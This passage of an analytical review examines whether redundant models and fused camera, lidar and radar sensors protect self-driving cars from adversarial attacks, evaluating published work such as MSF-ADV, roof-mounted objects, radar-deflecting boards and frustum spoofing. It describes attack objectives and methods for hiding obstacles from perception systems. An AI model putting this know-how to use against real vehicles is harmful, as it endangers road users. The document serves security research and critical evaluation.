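Hsu and colleagues prove that the chance of fooling a majority vote can fall exponentially as the group grows. Let k be the number of models, which is odd, and let p be the highest probability with which the attack fools any one of them. If p is below one half and the models' failures on the altered input are independent, then

P(majority wrong) ≤ (2√(p(1 − p)))^k.

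For p = 0.2, the expression in brackets is 0.8, so the bound is just under 1% for 21 models and about one in six billion for 101.

The theorem assumes independence outright, although the diversity of the models was supposed to establish it. Hsu and colleagues also give a version for models whose failures have a pairwise correlation of at most ρ:

P(majority wrong) ≤ V / (V + k(½ − p)²), where V = p(1 − p)[1 + (k − 1)ρ].

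This bound no longer falls to zero as the group grows. With p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.1, it stays above 15% for any number of models. With ρ = 0.6, about the correlation that Gottschalk and colleagues measured on ordinary images, it stays above 51%, higher than the 20% for a single model. The vote may do better than these bounds, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

A joint attack can make the models' failures correlated even if they fail independently on ordinary inputs. Suppose an attacker can alter 60% of pictures so that 51 of 101 models fail, with a different 51 each time, and has no effect on the rest. Each model is then wrong on only about 30% of pictures. If the failures were independent, the vote would be wrong on at most 0.02% of pictures, but it is wrong on 60% because the attacker has arranged the failures to form a majority. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the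 failures are independent.

Hsu and colleagues tested attacks on several models at once, using decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions. They chose up to ten trees that disagreed as much as possible and searched for changes to the input that would fool all of them. The more trees they attacked together, the less the attack harmed each one. This is better evidence than a transfer test that diversity helps, because the attack was aimed at the whole group.

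This result may not carry over to perception networks. Trees have no useful gradients, so the researchers had to search through combinations of the trees' decision regions, and they stopped at ten because of the computing time. Neural networks have gradients, so a joint search takes much less computation. The researchers also tried to fool every tree, whereas a majority vote fails when just over half are wrong.

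### Secret random selection

A system can choose one of several models at random for each picture instead of taking a vote. The attacker may know all the models but can't know which one will be used. If an altered picture fools six of ten equally likely models, it succeeds 60% of the time against random selection and every time against a majority vote. But a picture that fools only four of the ten still succeeds 40% of the time against random selection, while the vote would always stop it.

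With the pair of orthogonal linear classifiers, keeping the choice of classifier secret helps only if the attacker can't defeat both at once. An attacker who can move the picture a distance of 1.2 can defeat either classifier but not both, and so succeeds half the time against a random choice between them. If the attacker is trying to hide an obstacle, a car that runs both classifiers and reacts if either detects an obstacle is safer, because this attack never succeeds against it. At a distance of 1.41 or more, the attacker can defeat both, so the random choice makes no difference. Unlike a correct password guess in Littlewood and Strigini's example, which opens only one server, a single picture can work against every model.

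How often the system picks a new model also matters. Suppose an altered stop sign fools six of ten models in each of 30 images, and the car remembers the sign once it detects it in any image. If the car picks a model at random for each image, the probability that the sign stays hidden in all 30 is 0.6³⁰, or about one in 4.5 million. If it picks one model at random for the whole drive, the probability is 60%. With a fake sign, picking a new model often makes the attacker almost certain to succeed, because the car has to detect the sign only once.

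To attack a randomized system, Tramèr and colleagues describe averaging the gradient over many random draws:

average gradient ≈ (1/n) × Σ_i ∇f_{r_i}(x),

where r_i is the outcome of the i-th draw and f_{r_i} is the model that results from it. This finds changes that work against the models on average, without any need to predict the next draw. Zhang and colleagues used it against the random noise in the 2024 defence, and found no consistent benefit from averaging more than 100 draws.

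Averaging can also make a randomized system look safer than it is. If two linear classifiers have opposite gradients and equal margins, the average gradient is zero, so an attack that follows it never changes the input. An attacker who targets one of the two classifiers still succeeds half the time, but a tester who attacks only the average might conclude that the pair can't be attacked. A fair test of random selection therefore has to include attacks on subsets of the models as well as on their average.

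Hsu and colleagues propose a related use of diversity, in which an operator who detects an attack switches to another, equally accurate model. They tested this with ten image classifiers that shared most of one underlying network. An attack on one classifier lowered its accuracy from 97.3% to 44.0%, while the other nine averaged 61.7% on the same altered images. About two thirds of the accuracy loss therefore carried over to the other classifiers, although the researchers describe this as poor transfer. Each attack targeted only one classifier, so an attacker who targeted several at once could probably reduce the replacements' accuracy further.

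## One object that escapes camera and lidar together

The joint attacks described so far changed a single image that several networks processed. To attack both a camera and a lidar, a roadside attacker needs something physical that changes what each sensor records. According to step 5 of the argument, no practicable object or change to the scene can mislead sensors of different kinds at once. Several teams have looked for a counterexample, a single physical object that can do this, called a cross-modal object.

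### Paint, lasers and shape

Most physical attacks change the data of only one sensor. A sticker on a sign changes the colours in a camera image, but it is so thin that it barely changes where the lidar's pulses strike. Laser pulses aimed at a lidar can add false echoes to its point cloud, but Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, found no earlier work on whether such pulses would also fool a camera's detection network. An attacker could combine a sticker with a laser, but would then have to coordinate two attacks on a moving car.

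Cameras and lidar both respond to an object's shape. A dent in a traffic cone changes its outline and shading in the camera image and where the lidar's laser pulses land.

An object can affect the data from both sensors without fooling both, however. In *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), several of the same researchers printed an object whose shape they had optimized against a lidar network alone. The lidar software of Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, missed it in all 36 frames recorded from a moving car. A camera channel might still have detected the object, since the researchers had not designed its shape to fool a camera. *OBJVanish* (2025) also attacks lidar detectors alone, by altering the shape of pedestrian models and how strongly their surfaces reflect the laser. The change in reflectivity need not affect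 the camera image at all.

A second kind of sensor is a reasonable defence against such attacks. According to *Navigating Threats*, a survey of physical attacks on lidar (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024), the core assumption of sensor fusion is that at least one sensor will provide reliable information under most conditions. An object that escapes both camera and lidar directly tests that assumption.

### How MSF-ADV searches for a shape

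Cao and colleagues called their method MSF-ADV, where MSF stands for multi-sensor fusion. They reasoned that a suitable fusion step can always rely on an unaffected sensor, so the attack has to make both detection networks miss the object. When both miss it, the rule for combining finished detections doesn't matter, because there are no detections of the object to combine.

The search begins with a computer model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and repeats four steps:

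1. Place the model at various positions and angles in front of the car.
2. Calculate what the car's camera and lidar would record. Both views come from the same model and take account of where each sensor sits on the car, so a dent in the image also appears in the right place in the point cloud.
3. Run both detection networks and add up the confidence scores they give the object.
4. Shift the model's surface slightly in the direction that lowers the total.

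In simplified notation, the search minimises

average over positions t of [C_camera(S′, t) + C_lidar(S′, t)] + λ × R(S′),

where S′ is the altered shape, C_camera and C_lidar are the two confidence scores, R is a penalty for shapes that would be hard to make, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. A plain sum is less misleading here than it was for the margins in the previous section, since a confidence score can't fall below zero.

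Step 4 needs a gradient, which lidar software often doesn't provide. To save time, the software divides the space around the car into cells and summarises the points in each one, for example by counting them. The count stays the same when a point moves within a cell, then jumps when the point crosses into another. Cao and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the count during the search, much as attackers replace the vote when they target a voting group.

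The researchers considered only objects that someone could make and leave on a road without attracting attention. No part of the surface could move by more than a set limit, the surface had to stay fairly smooth, and the object couldn't extend below the road. They also left the colours unchanged, since unusual colours would make the object conspicuous.

To test whether the altered cone would pass unnoticed, the researchers showed pictures of cones to 105 people with driving experience. About 60% accepted the altered cone as a valid traffic cone, the same share as for the normal one, and fewer accepted two ordinary broken cones. But about 40% rejected even the normal cone, probably because the pictures looked artificial, so the result is only rough evidence that drivers would not notice the alteration.

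### Results in recorded scenes

For the main test, Cao and colleagues inserted objects digitally into recordings from KITTI, a public collection of camera and lidar data from real drives. They paired two lidar networks, from an older and a newer version of Apollo, with two camera networks, one from Apollo and YOLO v3, which the driving system Autoware.AI uses. For each type of object, they chose 100 scenes in which the networks detected the unaltered version every time. Each scene counted as one attempt, which succeeded only if both the camera and the lidar network missed the altered object.

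The altered traffic cone and an altered bench each went undetected by both pairs of networks tested in all 100 scenes. A child's toy car went undetected in 91% of scenes with the two newest Apollo networks and 97% with the other pair.

These rates are high partly because the researchers ran a separate search for each scene. The rates therefore measure how often an attacker who has recorded a road in advance can find a shape that works there, not how often one fixed object works on unfamiliar roads.

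Random dents of a similar average size hid the cone from both networks in only 8% of scenes, so the optimization accounts for most of the success. But 8% is a lot for dents that weren't designed to fool the networks, in scenes where both had detected the intact cone. Damage to a cone may therefore be a common cause of failure for both networks even without an attacker. The 8% is not an estimate for damaged cones on real roads, because the random dents were rougher than real wear and some points moved about five times as far as MSF-ADV allowed.

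The attack also succeeds less often when the permitted change is smaller. Against the newest Apollo pair, it succeeded in 93% of scenes with half the usual limit and in 76% with a quarter of the usual limit. The smoothness penalty didn't lower the success rate.

When Cao and colleagues placed the cone at random positions between 5 and 35 metres ahead of the car, both networks missed it about 96% of the time, compared with about 80% for a cone from a search that did not account for different positions. As with road signs, the attack's success rate over a whole approach could be much lower, because the car has many chances to detect the cone.

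### Printed objects and a simulated drive

Cao and colleagues ran three more tests to see whether the attack works outside recorded scenes. The table compares them with the main test.

| Test | Camera data | Lidar data | Who drove | Altered object | Normal object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded scenes | Real scene, simulated object | Real scene, simulated object | Nobody (single frames) | Escaped both in 91–100% of scenes | Detected in every scene |
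| Full-size printed block on a road | No results in the paper | Real | A person | Escaped lidar in 107 of 108 frames | Detected by lidar in 84 of 99 frames |
| Miniature printed cone in a laboratory | Real | Real, then scaled up | Nobody | Escaped both at 18 of 20 positions | Detected at 19 of 20 positions |
| Driving simulator | Simulated | Simulated | Apollo | Collision in 100 of 100 runs | Collision in none of 100 runs |

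The only full-scale test with reported figures covers lidar alone. The researchers drove a car with a roof-mounted lidar past a printed block that looked like an odd rock, then ran the recordings through the older Apollo network. They lost access to the car before they could test the camera in the same way.

The project page for *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* goes further than the paper. It lists a camera network for this test and describes a video in which the block "can never be detected by both camera and LiDAR". The wording could mean that neither sensor ever detected the block, or only that they never detected it at the same time. The page also does not report how often the camera network detected the ordinary box. A network that detects cars, people and cones might well ignore any box, in which case the attack would not have caused the camera's miss.

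The miniature test is the best physical evidence of a joint failure, because a real camera and a real lidar recorded the same printed cone. But it used only 20 positions, so the 90% result is compatible with a true rate from about 68% to 99%. The positions were also close together, at the equivalent of 3 to 3.5 metres from the sensors. Cao and colleagues give the braking distance at 25 miles per hour as 7 metres, so a car travelling at that speed could not stop in time if it first detected the cone within the tested range. The test therefore supports the claim that one printed shape can fool both channels, but it does not show that the shape stays hidden throughout an approach.

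In simulator tests, Apollo drove a virtual car at 30 km/h toward an altered cone in the middle of a single-lane road. Its camera and lidar channels both missed the cone in every frame of all 100 runs, and the car hit it each time. The runs used the same cone and road and differed only slightly in timing and path, so they show that the failure is repeatable but are closer to one independent test than to 100. A simulator also leaves out dirt, glare and other irregularities of real sensors, which could make the attack less reliable.

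No full-scale test used both sensors on a car that drove itself and reported figures for each sensor. The paper cites cost and safety as the reasons for not testing the complete attack on a real self-driving car.

### What the attacker has to know

MSF-ADV is a white-box attack, and the attacker must also have recorded camera and lidar data on the chosen road. Cao and colleagues argue that this is realistic because an attacker could buy or rent a car and reverse-engineer its software, or choose a car that runs open-source software. That is plausible for a well-funded attacker, but much harder than printing an object.

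They also tried a search that uses the networks' outputs but not their gradients. An attacker could run this search by feeding data into the software, without seeing inside it. After 2,000 trial shapes per scene, it had succeeded in 9% of scenes, little better than random dents. According to the project page, a longer search might do better.

An attacker without access to the software would have to rely on transfer. Toy cars made to fool one pair of networks, one for lidar and one for camera, fooled other pairs about 75% of the time on average. But the test used only two lidar networks and two camera networks, so in eight of the twelve possible transfers between pairs, one network stayed the same. The average would still be 75% if the attack succeeded 95% of the time in those eight cases and only 35% of the time in the four where both networks changed. The transfer rate to a completely unfamiliar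 car could therefore be far lower.

In the miniature test, the printed cone also escaped detection at 17 of 20 positions when the researchers replaced the newer lidar network with the older one and kept the same camera network. The normal cone escaped too at three of those 17 positions.

All of these networks predate the paper's publication in 2021, so the results don't establish that current cars are vulnerable. By May 2021 the team had notified 31 companies that develop or test autonomous vehicles. Of the 19 that replied, most were still investigating whether the attack affected them. The team also acknowledges on the project page that two driving systems may be too few to support a general conclusion.

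### Emergency braking and other defences

Many cars have an automatic emergency brake that works separately from the main driving software, often with radar or ultrasonic sensors. Cao and colleagues argue that it would not make the attack harmless, because such brakes failed to prevent a crash 60% of the time in tests of popular car models, and a car that brakes hard may be hit from behind.

Both points are fair, but they don't justify ignoring the emergency brake. The article cited for the 60% is about pedestrians, and the figure may differ for a cone or a block. Even a brake that fails 60% of the time would prevent 40% of the collisions, provided the altered shape doesn't impair it. The simulator's 100% collision rate applies to a car without this protection, because the listed software includes no separate emergency brake. A collision from behind requires a vehicle following too closely,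 which the attacker can't arrange with a cone alone.

The researchers tested several defences for the networks themselves. Four of them process the sensor data before detection, for example by reducing its precision or compressing the image. Smoothing the data worked best, lowering the attack's success rate against the newest Apollo pair from 100% to 66% without affecting detection of the normal cone. Stronger processing eventually raised the success rate again, because the networks could no longer detect even a normal cone.

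For the other defences, the researchers retrained the camera network, YOLO v3, because Baidu had not released the training data for Apollo's networks. Adding altered objects to the training data reduced the attack's success rate for benches to 69%. A form of adversarial training, which creates new attacks during training, reduced it only to 95%, perhaps because the researchers had to simplify those attacks to save time.

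None of these attacks was adapted to the defence. Smoothing is also part of feature squeezing, which He and colleagues defeated with a joint attack, so 66% is probably too low for an attacker who knows about the smoothing.

Another approach is to look for traces that the object leaves even when the network misses it. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2022) points out that a hidden object still blocks laser pulses, which leaves a gap, or shadow, in the point cloud behind it. Small dents in the object can lower the network's confidence score, but they can't easily remove the shadow. Checking for shadows could help even though it uses the same lidar, unless the attacker finds a shape that also defeats the shadow detector.

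Cao and colleagues also suggest adding radar, or placing more cameras and lidars in different positions so that one shape has to escape detection from several angles at once, but they tested neither idea.

### Objects on the roof of a car

Other researchers have tried to hide a whole car by placing an object on its roof. *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (2020) did this for lidar alone, and noted that something similar could happen without an attacker, because people carry furniture and sports equipment on their cars. Tu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, extended the idea to detectors that use both camera and lidar, and found that a single object could hide different cars. They also report that adversarial training, combined with removing noise from the network's features,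 made the detectors considerably more robust.

Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection*, measured how much each sensor contributes. They optimized one object's shape and colours on 3,712 KITTI frames and tested it digitally on 3,769 others, so unlike MSF-ADV's objects, it had to work in scenes not used to optimize it. They attacked two detectors. In the cascaded detector, a camera network picks out image areas that may contain a car, and a lidar network then examines only those areas. The fused detector uses feature-level fusion. The table gives the share of previously detected cars that each detector failed to locate accurately.

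| Object on the roof | Cascaded detector | Fused detector |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey sphere | 24.4% | 5.5% |
| Optimized shape | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| Optimized colours | 42.8% | 48.6% |
| Optimized shape and colours | 55.6% | 63.2% |

The plain sphere, which serves as a control, accounts for nearly half of the final success rate against the cascaded detector, so this detector has trouble with any car that carries something on its roof. Abdelfattah and colleagues counted a car as undetected if no box overlapped its true position closely enough. When the attack succeeded by this measure, the cascaded detector often still reported a car but put the box in the wrong place. That error can also be dangerous, but less so than reporting no car.

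Neither detector gives the car two independent channels. The cascaded detector examines only areas where the camera network has found something, so an object that fools the camera goes undetected however good the lidar data are. The fused detector was hardly affected by shape alone but failed on almost half of the cars when only the colours changed, which suggests that it relied heavily on the camera. Adding the optimized shape raised the failure rate by a further 15 percentage points. Part of that increase may also come through the camera, since a new shape changes the image as well as the point cloud.

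These results show that a system with two kinds of sensor can still fail when one of them is fooled. They are weaker evidence for step 5 than MSF-ADV's results because they don't show two separate detections failing together.

### Newer detectors that remember earlier frames

Many recent detectors convert sensor data into an overhead map of the scene and combine it with data from earlier moments. An object might then have to be hidden in the earlier data as well as the current data. In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) designed an attack on such detectors. They digitally inserted a traffic cone into nuScenes, a newer public collection of recorded drives, and kept it at a fixed place on the road while the car moved. For each earlier moment that a detector uses, they calculated what the sensors would have recorded from the car's position at that time.

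They attacked BEVFusion and DeepInteraction, which merge camera and lidar features, and BEVFormer, which uses only cameras. For each detector, they optimized one cone on a set of training scenes and tested it in different scenes. An attack succeeded if the detector's confidence in the cone fell from at least 0.3 to below 0.3. They also adapted MSF-ADV to the same task. The table gives the success rates on 142 to 179 placements per detector.

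| Detector | Adapted MSF-ADV (shape) | AdvMTO, colours only | AdvMTO, shape only | AdvMTO, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInteraction (camera and lidar) | 72.5% | 100% | 33.8% | 100% |
| BEVFusion (camera and lidar) | 3.0% | 22.9% | 60.2% | 80.7% |
| BEVFormer (cameras only) | 41.9% | 85.5% | – | – |

The adapted MSF-ADV is an independent test of the method, but its 3.0% success rate against BEVFusion is not a failed replication because the test conditions differed. Cui and colleagues required one shape to work in every scene, whereas the original method searched for a new shape for each scene, and they used different detectors and recordings. The 3.0% also doesn't show that BEVFusion resists changes of shape, since AdvMTO's own shape change succeeded 60.2% of the time, even though it was chosen from only twelve candidates and stayed within a tighter limit. The adapted search probably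 failed to find shapes that would have worked.

A strict replication would require printing the original cone again and testing it with other sensors. *Demo* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents the original road and simulator tests again without new results, so it is not a replication. The roof objects support the general idea because other teams developed them with different detectors, but their experiments were not physical tests of MSF-ADV.

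Cui and colleagues also measured each sensor's contribution by replacing one sensor's data at a time with data from the altered cone. On DeepInteraction, the altered camera data alone hid the cone in all 181 placements, and the altered lidar data alone hid it in 51. Lidar mattered more on BEVFusion, where the altered camera data alone hid the cone in 44 of 180 placements, the altered lidar data alone in 116, and both together in 148. An attacker therefore doesn't always need to fool both sensors to defeat a fused detector, since the right colours were enough against DeepInteraction.

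BEVFormer's memory of earlier images can help the attacker. Cui and colleagues kept the current image of the altered cone the same and changed only the earlier ones. The attack succeeded 71% of the time when the earlier images showed a normal cone and 86% of the time when they showed the altered cone. A memory for stop signs needs only one correct detection, but BEVFormer's memory blends information from earlier images, so an object that misleads the camera throughout the approach also corrupts the memory.

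The test conditions limit how far these figures apply to a real drive. In the main tests the cone was 6.5 metres ahead, slightly less than the braking distance at 25 miles per hour. Cui and colleagues also tested other distances, using cones optimized for several viewing angles. BEVFormer's average confidence in the altered cone rose from 0.07 at 6.5 metres to 0.60 at 10 metres, twice the threshold, so a car using it would probably have detected the cone before getting close. The attacks on the two fused detectors remained more effective at 10 metres, but the team tested no greater distances.

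Only 181 of the 450 candidate placements qualified for the tests, because in the others at least one detector gave even the normal cone a score below 0.3. The cone was already hard for these detectors to detect. BEVFusion's average confidence in the normal cone was only 0.44, so the attack did not have to lower it much.

AdvMTO is also entirely digital. Cui and colleagues did not test a printed and painted cone on real sensors, which they leave to future work. The attack requires full knowledge of the detector, and they made a separate cone for each detector without reporting whether it fools the others. Their results show that the danger extends to newer designs that merge sensor data, but not that one cone can defeat two separately designed systems.

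## Adding radar, and attacks that work through the fusion step

Step 5 of the argument seems safer when a car also has radar, because a shape or colour pattern that fools the camera and lidar may leave the radar echo unchanged. But step 6 assumes that fusion adds no weakness of its own, and some attacks make the combined result wrong by misleading only one sensor.

Attackers can defeat a redundant system in three ways. They can use one object that changes what every sensor records, like the altered traffic cone in the MSF-ADV experiments. They can coordinate separate signals, for example by projecting an image of a pedestrian onto the road for the camera while sending the lidar false echoes that appear to come from the same spot. Or they can mislead one sensor and rely on the fusion step to pass the error on.

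Only the cross-modal object is a common physical stimulus, so removing the cone restores both channels. With coordinated signals, the attacker's plan is a common cause, but each sensor fails for its own physical reason, and the attacker must make both attacks work at the same moment. If each attack independently succeeds on half of all attempts, both succeed together on only a quarter, so the additional sensor still gives some protection. When an error spreads through fusion, the other sensors haven't failed, and adding more sensors helps only if the fusion step uses their data to correct the error.

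### Hiding a car from three sensors

*Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes an object that hides a car from camera, lidar and radar. The object is a board with a colour pattern and a layer of metal foil, and it works only by reflecting light and radio waves.

The board's colour pattern changes the camera image in a way that lowers the detection network's confidence score for the car behind the board. The board also reflects laser pulses, which adds some points to the lidar's point cloud and blocks others. Its smooth metal acts as a mirror for radar and, when tilted, deflects radio waves that would otherwise have reached the car and returned to the sensor. Radar software ignores echoes below a threshold based on the background noise, so the attacker can hide the car by weakening its echo below that threshold, without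 covering the whole car. A lower threshold would make the car harder to hide, but it would also cause false alarms from trees and lamp posts.

In simplified form, the search for suitable boards minimises

C_camera + C_lidar + C_radar + α × (number of boards) + β × (total area),

where the first three terms are the channels' confidence in the car, and α and β set how much the attacker cares about keeping the boards few and small. A conventional radar channel has no confidence score, so Zhu and colleagues constructed one:

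C_radar = 1 / (1 + e^(T − E)),

where E is the strength of the car's echo and T is the threshold. The score is one half when the echo is exactly at the threshold, and it approaches zero as the echo weakens. As with MSF-ADV, late fusion has nothing to combine if no channel detects the car.

The researchers tested the boards by driving a car with all three sensors towards a target car, from 30 metres away to 5 metres, several times in each of two scenes. Two drones held a pair of boards in place. In a further test, the researchers disguised the boards as advertising on the target car. The table gives the share of frames in which each channel detected the target car. The final column is partly calculated from the others.

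| Test | Frames | Camera | Lidar | Radar | At least one channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boards | 343 | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Boards held by drones | 351 | 7% | 4% | 0% | 10% |
| No boards (advertising test) | 161 | 100% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Boards disguised as advertising | 138 | 1% | 6% | 0% | 6–7% |

With the drones, all three channels missed the car in 90% of frames. Multiplying the channels' miss rates in those frames gives almost the same figure (0.93 × 0.96 × 1.00 = 89%). The multiplication in step 7 is therefore accurate here, but this is not reassuring, because one attack design raised all three miss rates close to 100%. Multiplying the ordinary miss rates would have given a joint failure rate of almost zero.

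The 351 frames came from repeated approaches in only two scenes, so they amount to far fewer than 351 independent tests. But the average detection rate stayed between 7% and 12% when the researchers made moderate changes to the same kind of test, varying the car's speed or its position in the road, or letting another vehicle pass.

### From missed frames to a collision

No channel detected the car from more than 15 metres away. At least one channel detected it in 5% of frames between 15 and 10 metres, and in 24% between 10 and 5 metres. Zhu and colleagues then fed the perception results into Apollo's planning software. The planned drive ended 8 metres short of the car without the boards, but in a simulated collision in both scenes when the boards were present.

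Zhu and colleagues point out that a car may need more than 10 metres to brake. It probably wouldn't need that much at their own test speeds of up to 20 miles per hour, since Cao and colleagues gave the braking distance at 25 miles per hour as 7 metres. Zhu and colleagues' other reason is more convincing. Tracking software commonly ignores an object until it has been detected several times within a short period, so that the car doesn't brake for every false alarm. Scattered detections in the last few metres may therefore not trigger braking. In contrast, the commercial cars keep a stop sign in memory after recognising it only once.

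The attacker in this study has full knowledge of the victim's fusion system and can choose the road, the weather and the target car. Zhu and colleagues defend this assumption on the same grounds as Cao and colleagues, and add that the attacker may want only one success in a well-chosen place. That is reasonable for a determined attacker, but the study doesn't test whether boards made for one system hide a car from another. The networks in the test car, YOLO v3 and PointPillars, also date from 2018 and 2019.

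### What radar adds

Zhu and colleagues compared their boards with an earlier attack in 100 recorded scenes from KITTI. The earlier attack used a printed object on a car's roof, designed to fool cameras and lidar. They simulated the radar data, which KITTI doesn't include, and made separate boards for each scene. The table again gives the share of scenes in which each channel detected the car.

| Attack | Camera | Lidar | Radar | Car hidden from all three |
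|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier rooftop object | 1% | 51% | 100% | 0% |
| Boards at random positions, otherwise optimized | 45% | 93% | 88% | 1% |
| Fully optimized boards | 3% | 2% | 1% | 94% |

The random positions are a useful control because they show that not just any board near a car will hide it. Radar stopped the attack with the rooftop object every time. But it offered little protection once the researchers included it in the search, much as voting groups of networks offered little protection against joint attacks.

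Retraining the detection system to depend less on the most vulnerable board positions substantially reduced the attack's success rate, but the attack still hid the car from all three sensors in about half of the scenes.

### How much a fusion system relies on each sensor

An additional sensor gives little protection if the fusion step barely uses its data. Zhu and colleagues propose a way to estimate each sensor's influence:

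1. Place boards in a recorded scene and change only their colours, which affects mainly the camera. Record the largest change in the system's final confidence in the car.
2. Do the same for the boards' tilt, which affects mainly the radar, and for their position, which they use to represent the lidar.
3. Scale the three changes so that they add up to one, then average the results over many scenes.

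The table gives these shares for five of the seven systems they examined. In cascaded fusion, one sensor's detections determine where the system looks in the other sensors' data.

| System | Type of fusion | Lidar | Camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WBFusion | Late | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| BEVFusion | Feature-level | 0.81 | 0.19 | – |
| CRFNet | Feature-level | – | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| RRPN | Cascaded | – | 0.01 | 0.99 |
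| HD-FPNet | Cascaded | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.09 |

HD-FPNet uses all three sensors, but the camera's share is almost three quarters. Suppose a system used these shares as weights to average the sensors' confidence, and reported a car if the average was above 0.5. If every sensor starts at 0.9 and an attacker reduces the camera's confidence to zero, the average falls to 0.59 with WBFusion's weights and 0.25 with HD-FPNet's, so only the system with WBFusion's weights would still report the car. Real fusion networks don't compute a simple average, but one dominant sensor can have much the same effect.

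Zhu and colleagues conclude that WBFusion is more robust than the feature-level and cascaded systems. The even shares support this for attacks on a single sensor, but their boards can still defeat late fusion by misleading all three sensors. The shares also don't measure how easy a system is to fool. They always add up to one, so a system that hardly reacts to the boards can have the same shares as one that fails completely.

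Using the boards' position to represent the lidar is also a problem, because in the researchers' measurements, moving the boards changed the camera and radar channels' confidence even more than the lidar channel's. The lidar's share may therefore include effects that came through the other sensors. For BEVFusion, Cui and colleagues ran a cleaner test that replaced one sensor's data at a time, and it gave the same ranking. The ranking therefore seems sound for that design, even if the exact shares are not.

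### A correct camera image and a false distance

Some fusion systems accept an object only if camera and lidar data agree. This prevents an attacker from creating a ghost by deceiving the lidar alone, at least when the attack is simple. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied attackers who use a laser to add false points to a lidar's point cloud. When the points formed a ghost car where the camera detected nothing, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time against some fusion systems.

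They then developed the frustum attack, which puts the false points in line with a real car. A camera shows an object's direction but doesn't measure its distance, so the box around a car in the image could belong to anything inside a widening region of space that starts at the camera and extends through the box. This region is called a frustum, after the shape of a pyramid with its top cut off. False points anywhere inside it match the box, whether they are closer than the real car or farther away.

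Suppose a real car is 40 metres ahead, and the attacker adds false lidar points 15 metres ahead in the same direction. The camera channel correctly reports a car in that direction, and the lidar data seem to show its distance. The system may then report a car at 15 metres and brake hard. If the false points are behind the real car, the system may overestimate the car's distance and brake too late.

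In some cascaded systems, the false points also make the real car disappear. These systems match each camera detection with exactly one object in the lidar data. If the system matches the car's camera detection with the false points, it has no detection left to match with the car's real lidar points. Hallyburton and colleagues call this a translation, because the car appears to have moved.

The untouched camera doesn't prevent the error because it isn't a second channel for distance. Multiplying the two sensors' failure rates is a mistake, because the sensors don't measure all the same things. The camera image does contain a clue to distance, since a car at 15 metres should look more than twice as large as one at 40 metres, but the attack works against systems that don't make enough use of it.

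Hallyburton and colleagues tested eight detection systems, five of which combined camera and lidar, in more than 75 million simulated attacks and found all eight significantly vulnerable. They also tried the attack on a simulated Apollo car over longer sequences, and their experiments with real spoofing hardware support its feasibility. The attacker needs to know the target car's approximate position but nothing about the victim's networks, which is much less than attackers using cones or boards need to know. However, the attacker has to aim special equipment at a moving lidar.

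### Camera errors inside a shared network

A feature-level fusion system has a single detection network, so it cannot fall back on a separate lidar detection when the camera data are wrong. *Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a printed patch visible to the camera could defeat such systems without changing the lidar data. This is hard for an attacker because the camera usually contributes less than lidar to locating objects in three dimensions.

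The network combines numbers computed from the image with numbers from the point cloud, and all later layers work with the mixture. A large enough error in the image part can therefore lower the network's confidence in an object that the lidar recorded correctly. Training may contribute to the problem if camera and lidar agree in nearly all the training data, because the network then has little opportunity to learn which to rely on when they disagree.

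Cheng and colleagues first looked for the parts of an image where changes do the most damage. They let a computer alter the whole image and used a mask, with a value between 0 and 1 for each area, to control how strongly it could alter that area. The search minimised

(average squared confidence in the objects) + λ × (average squared mask value),

where λ sets how much weight the mask receives. Strong changes reduce the network's confidence but increase the second term, so the mask stays high only where changes are most effective. Cheng and colleagues call a network object-sensitive if the average mask value on objects is more than three times that on the background. Otherwise they call it globally sensitive, and a patch on the road or a wall may then hide objects near it.

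One of their examples shows how much this can matter. A patch on the road made BEVFusion-PKU miss objects nearby, but had no effect on DeepInteraction. A tester who tried only that patch might have concluded that DeepInteraction was safe from camera attacks, although the right colours on a traffic cone were enough to defeat it in the tests by Cui and colleagues. (BEVFusion-PKU is not the BEVFusion in the table above, which comes from a different team.)

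The full evaluation covered six fusion models and one camera-only model, with recordings from nuScenes. Patches on a target object lowered the models' average confidence in it from 0.728 to 0.156. For two globally sensitive models, patches on the background lowered the mean average precision from 0.824 to 0.353. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and counts both missed objects and false detections against the model. Cheng and colleagues also tested the attack in simulation and with physical patches.

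These results are strong evidence that an untouched lidar doesn't guarantee detection. They don't show what share of objects a car would miss, because an average confidence of 0.156 can include some objects above the detection threshold. The average drop may also be larger than for fusion models alone, because it includes a camera-only model.

Fusion can fail even when every sensor's data are correct. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, describes a 2025 attack called DejaVu that only delays the data. Delaying the lidar data by one frame lowered a fusion detector's mean average precision by 88.5%. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels roughly a metre in that time, so the camera and lidar data no longer line up. An attacker would presumably need access to the car's internal data connections, which someone at the roadside doesn't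 have. But a fault in the car could cause the same delay, and step 6 is false for a system that such a delay damages this much.

### Phantoms in camera and lidar data

The clearest example of coordinated signals is *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026), which proposes using an infrared laser to project a false object for the camera while a second device makes the lidar record matching points. Both signals have to indicate the same place within a few hundredths of a second of each other. If they do, a fusion system that checks whether the sensors agree should accept the phantom as real.

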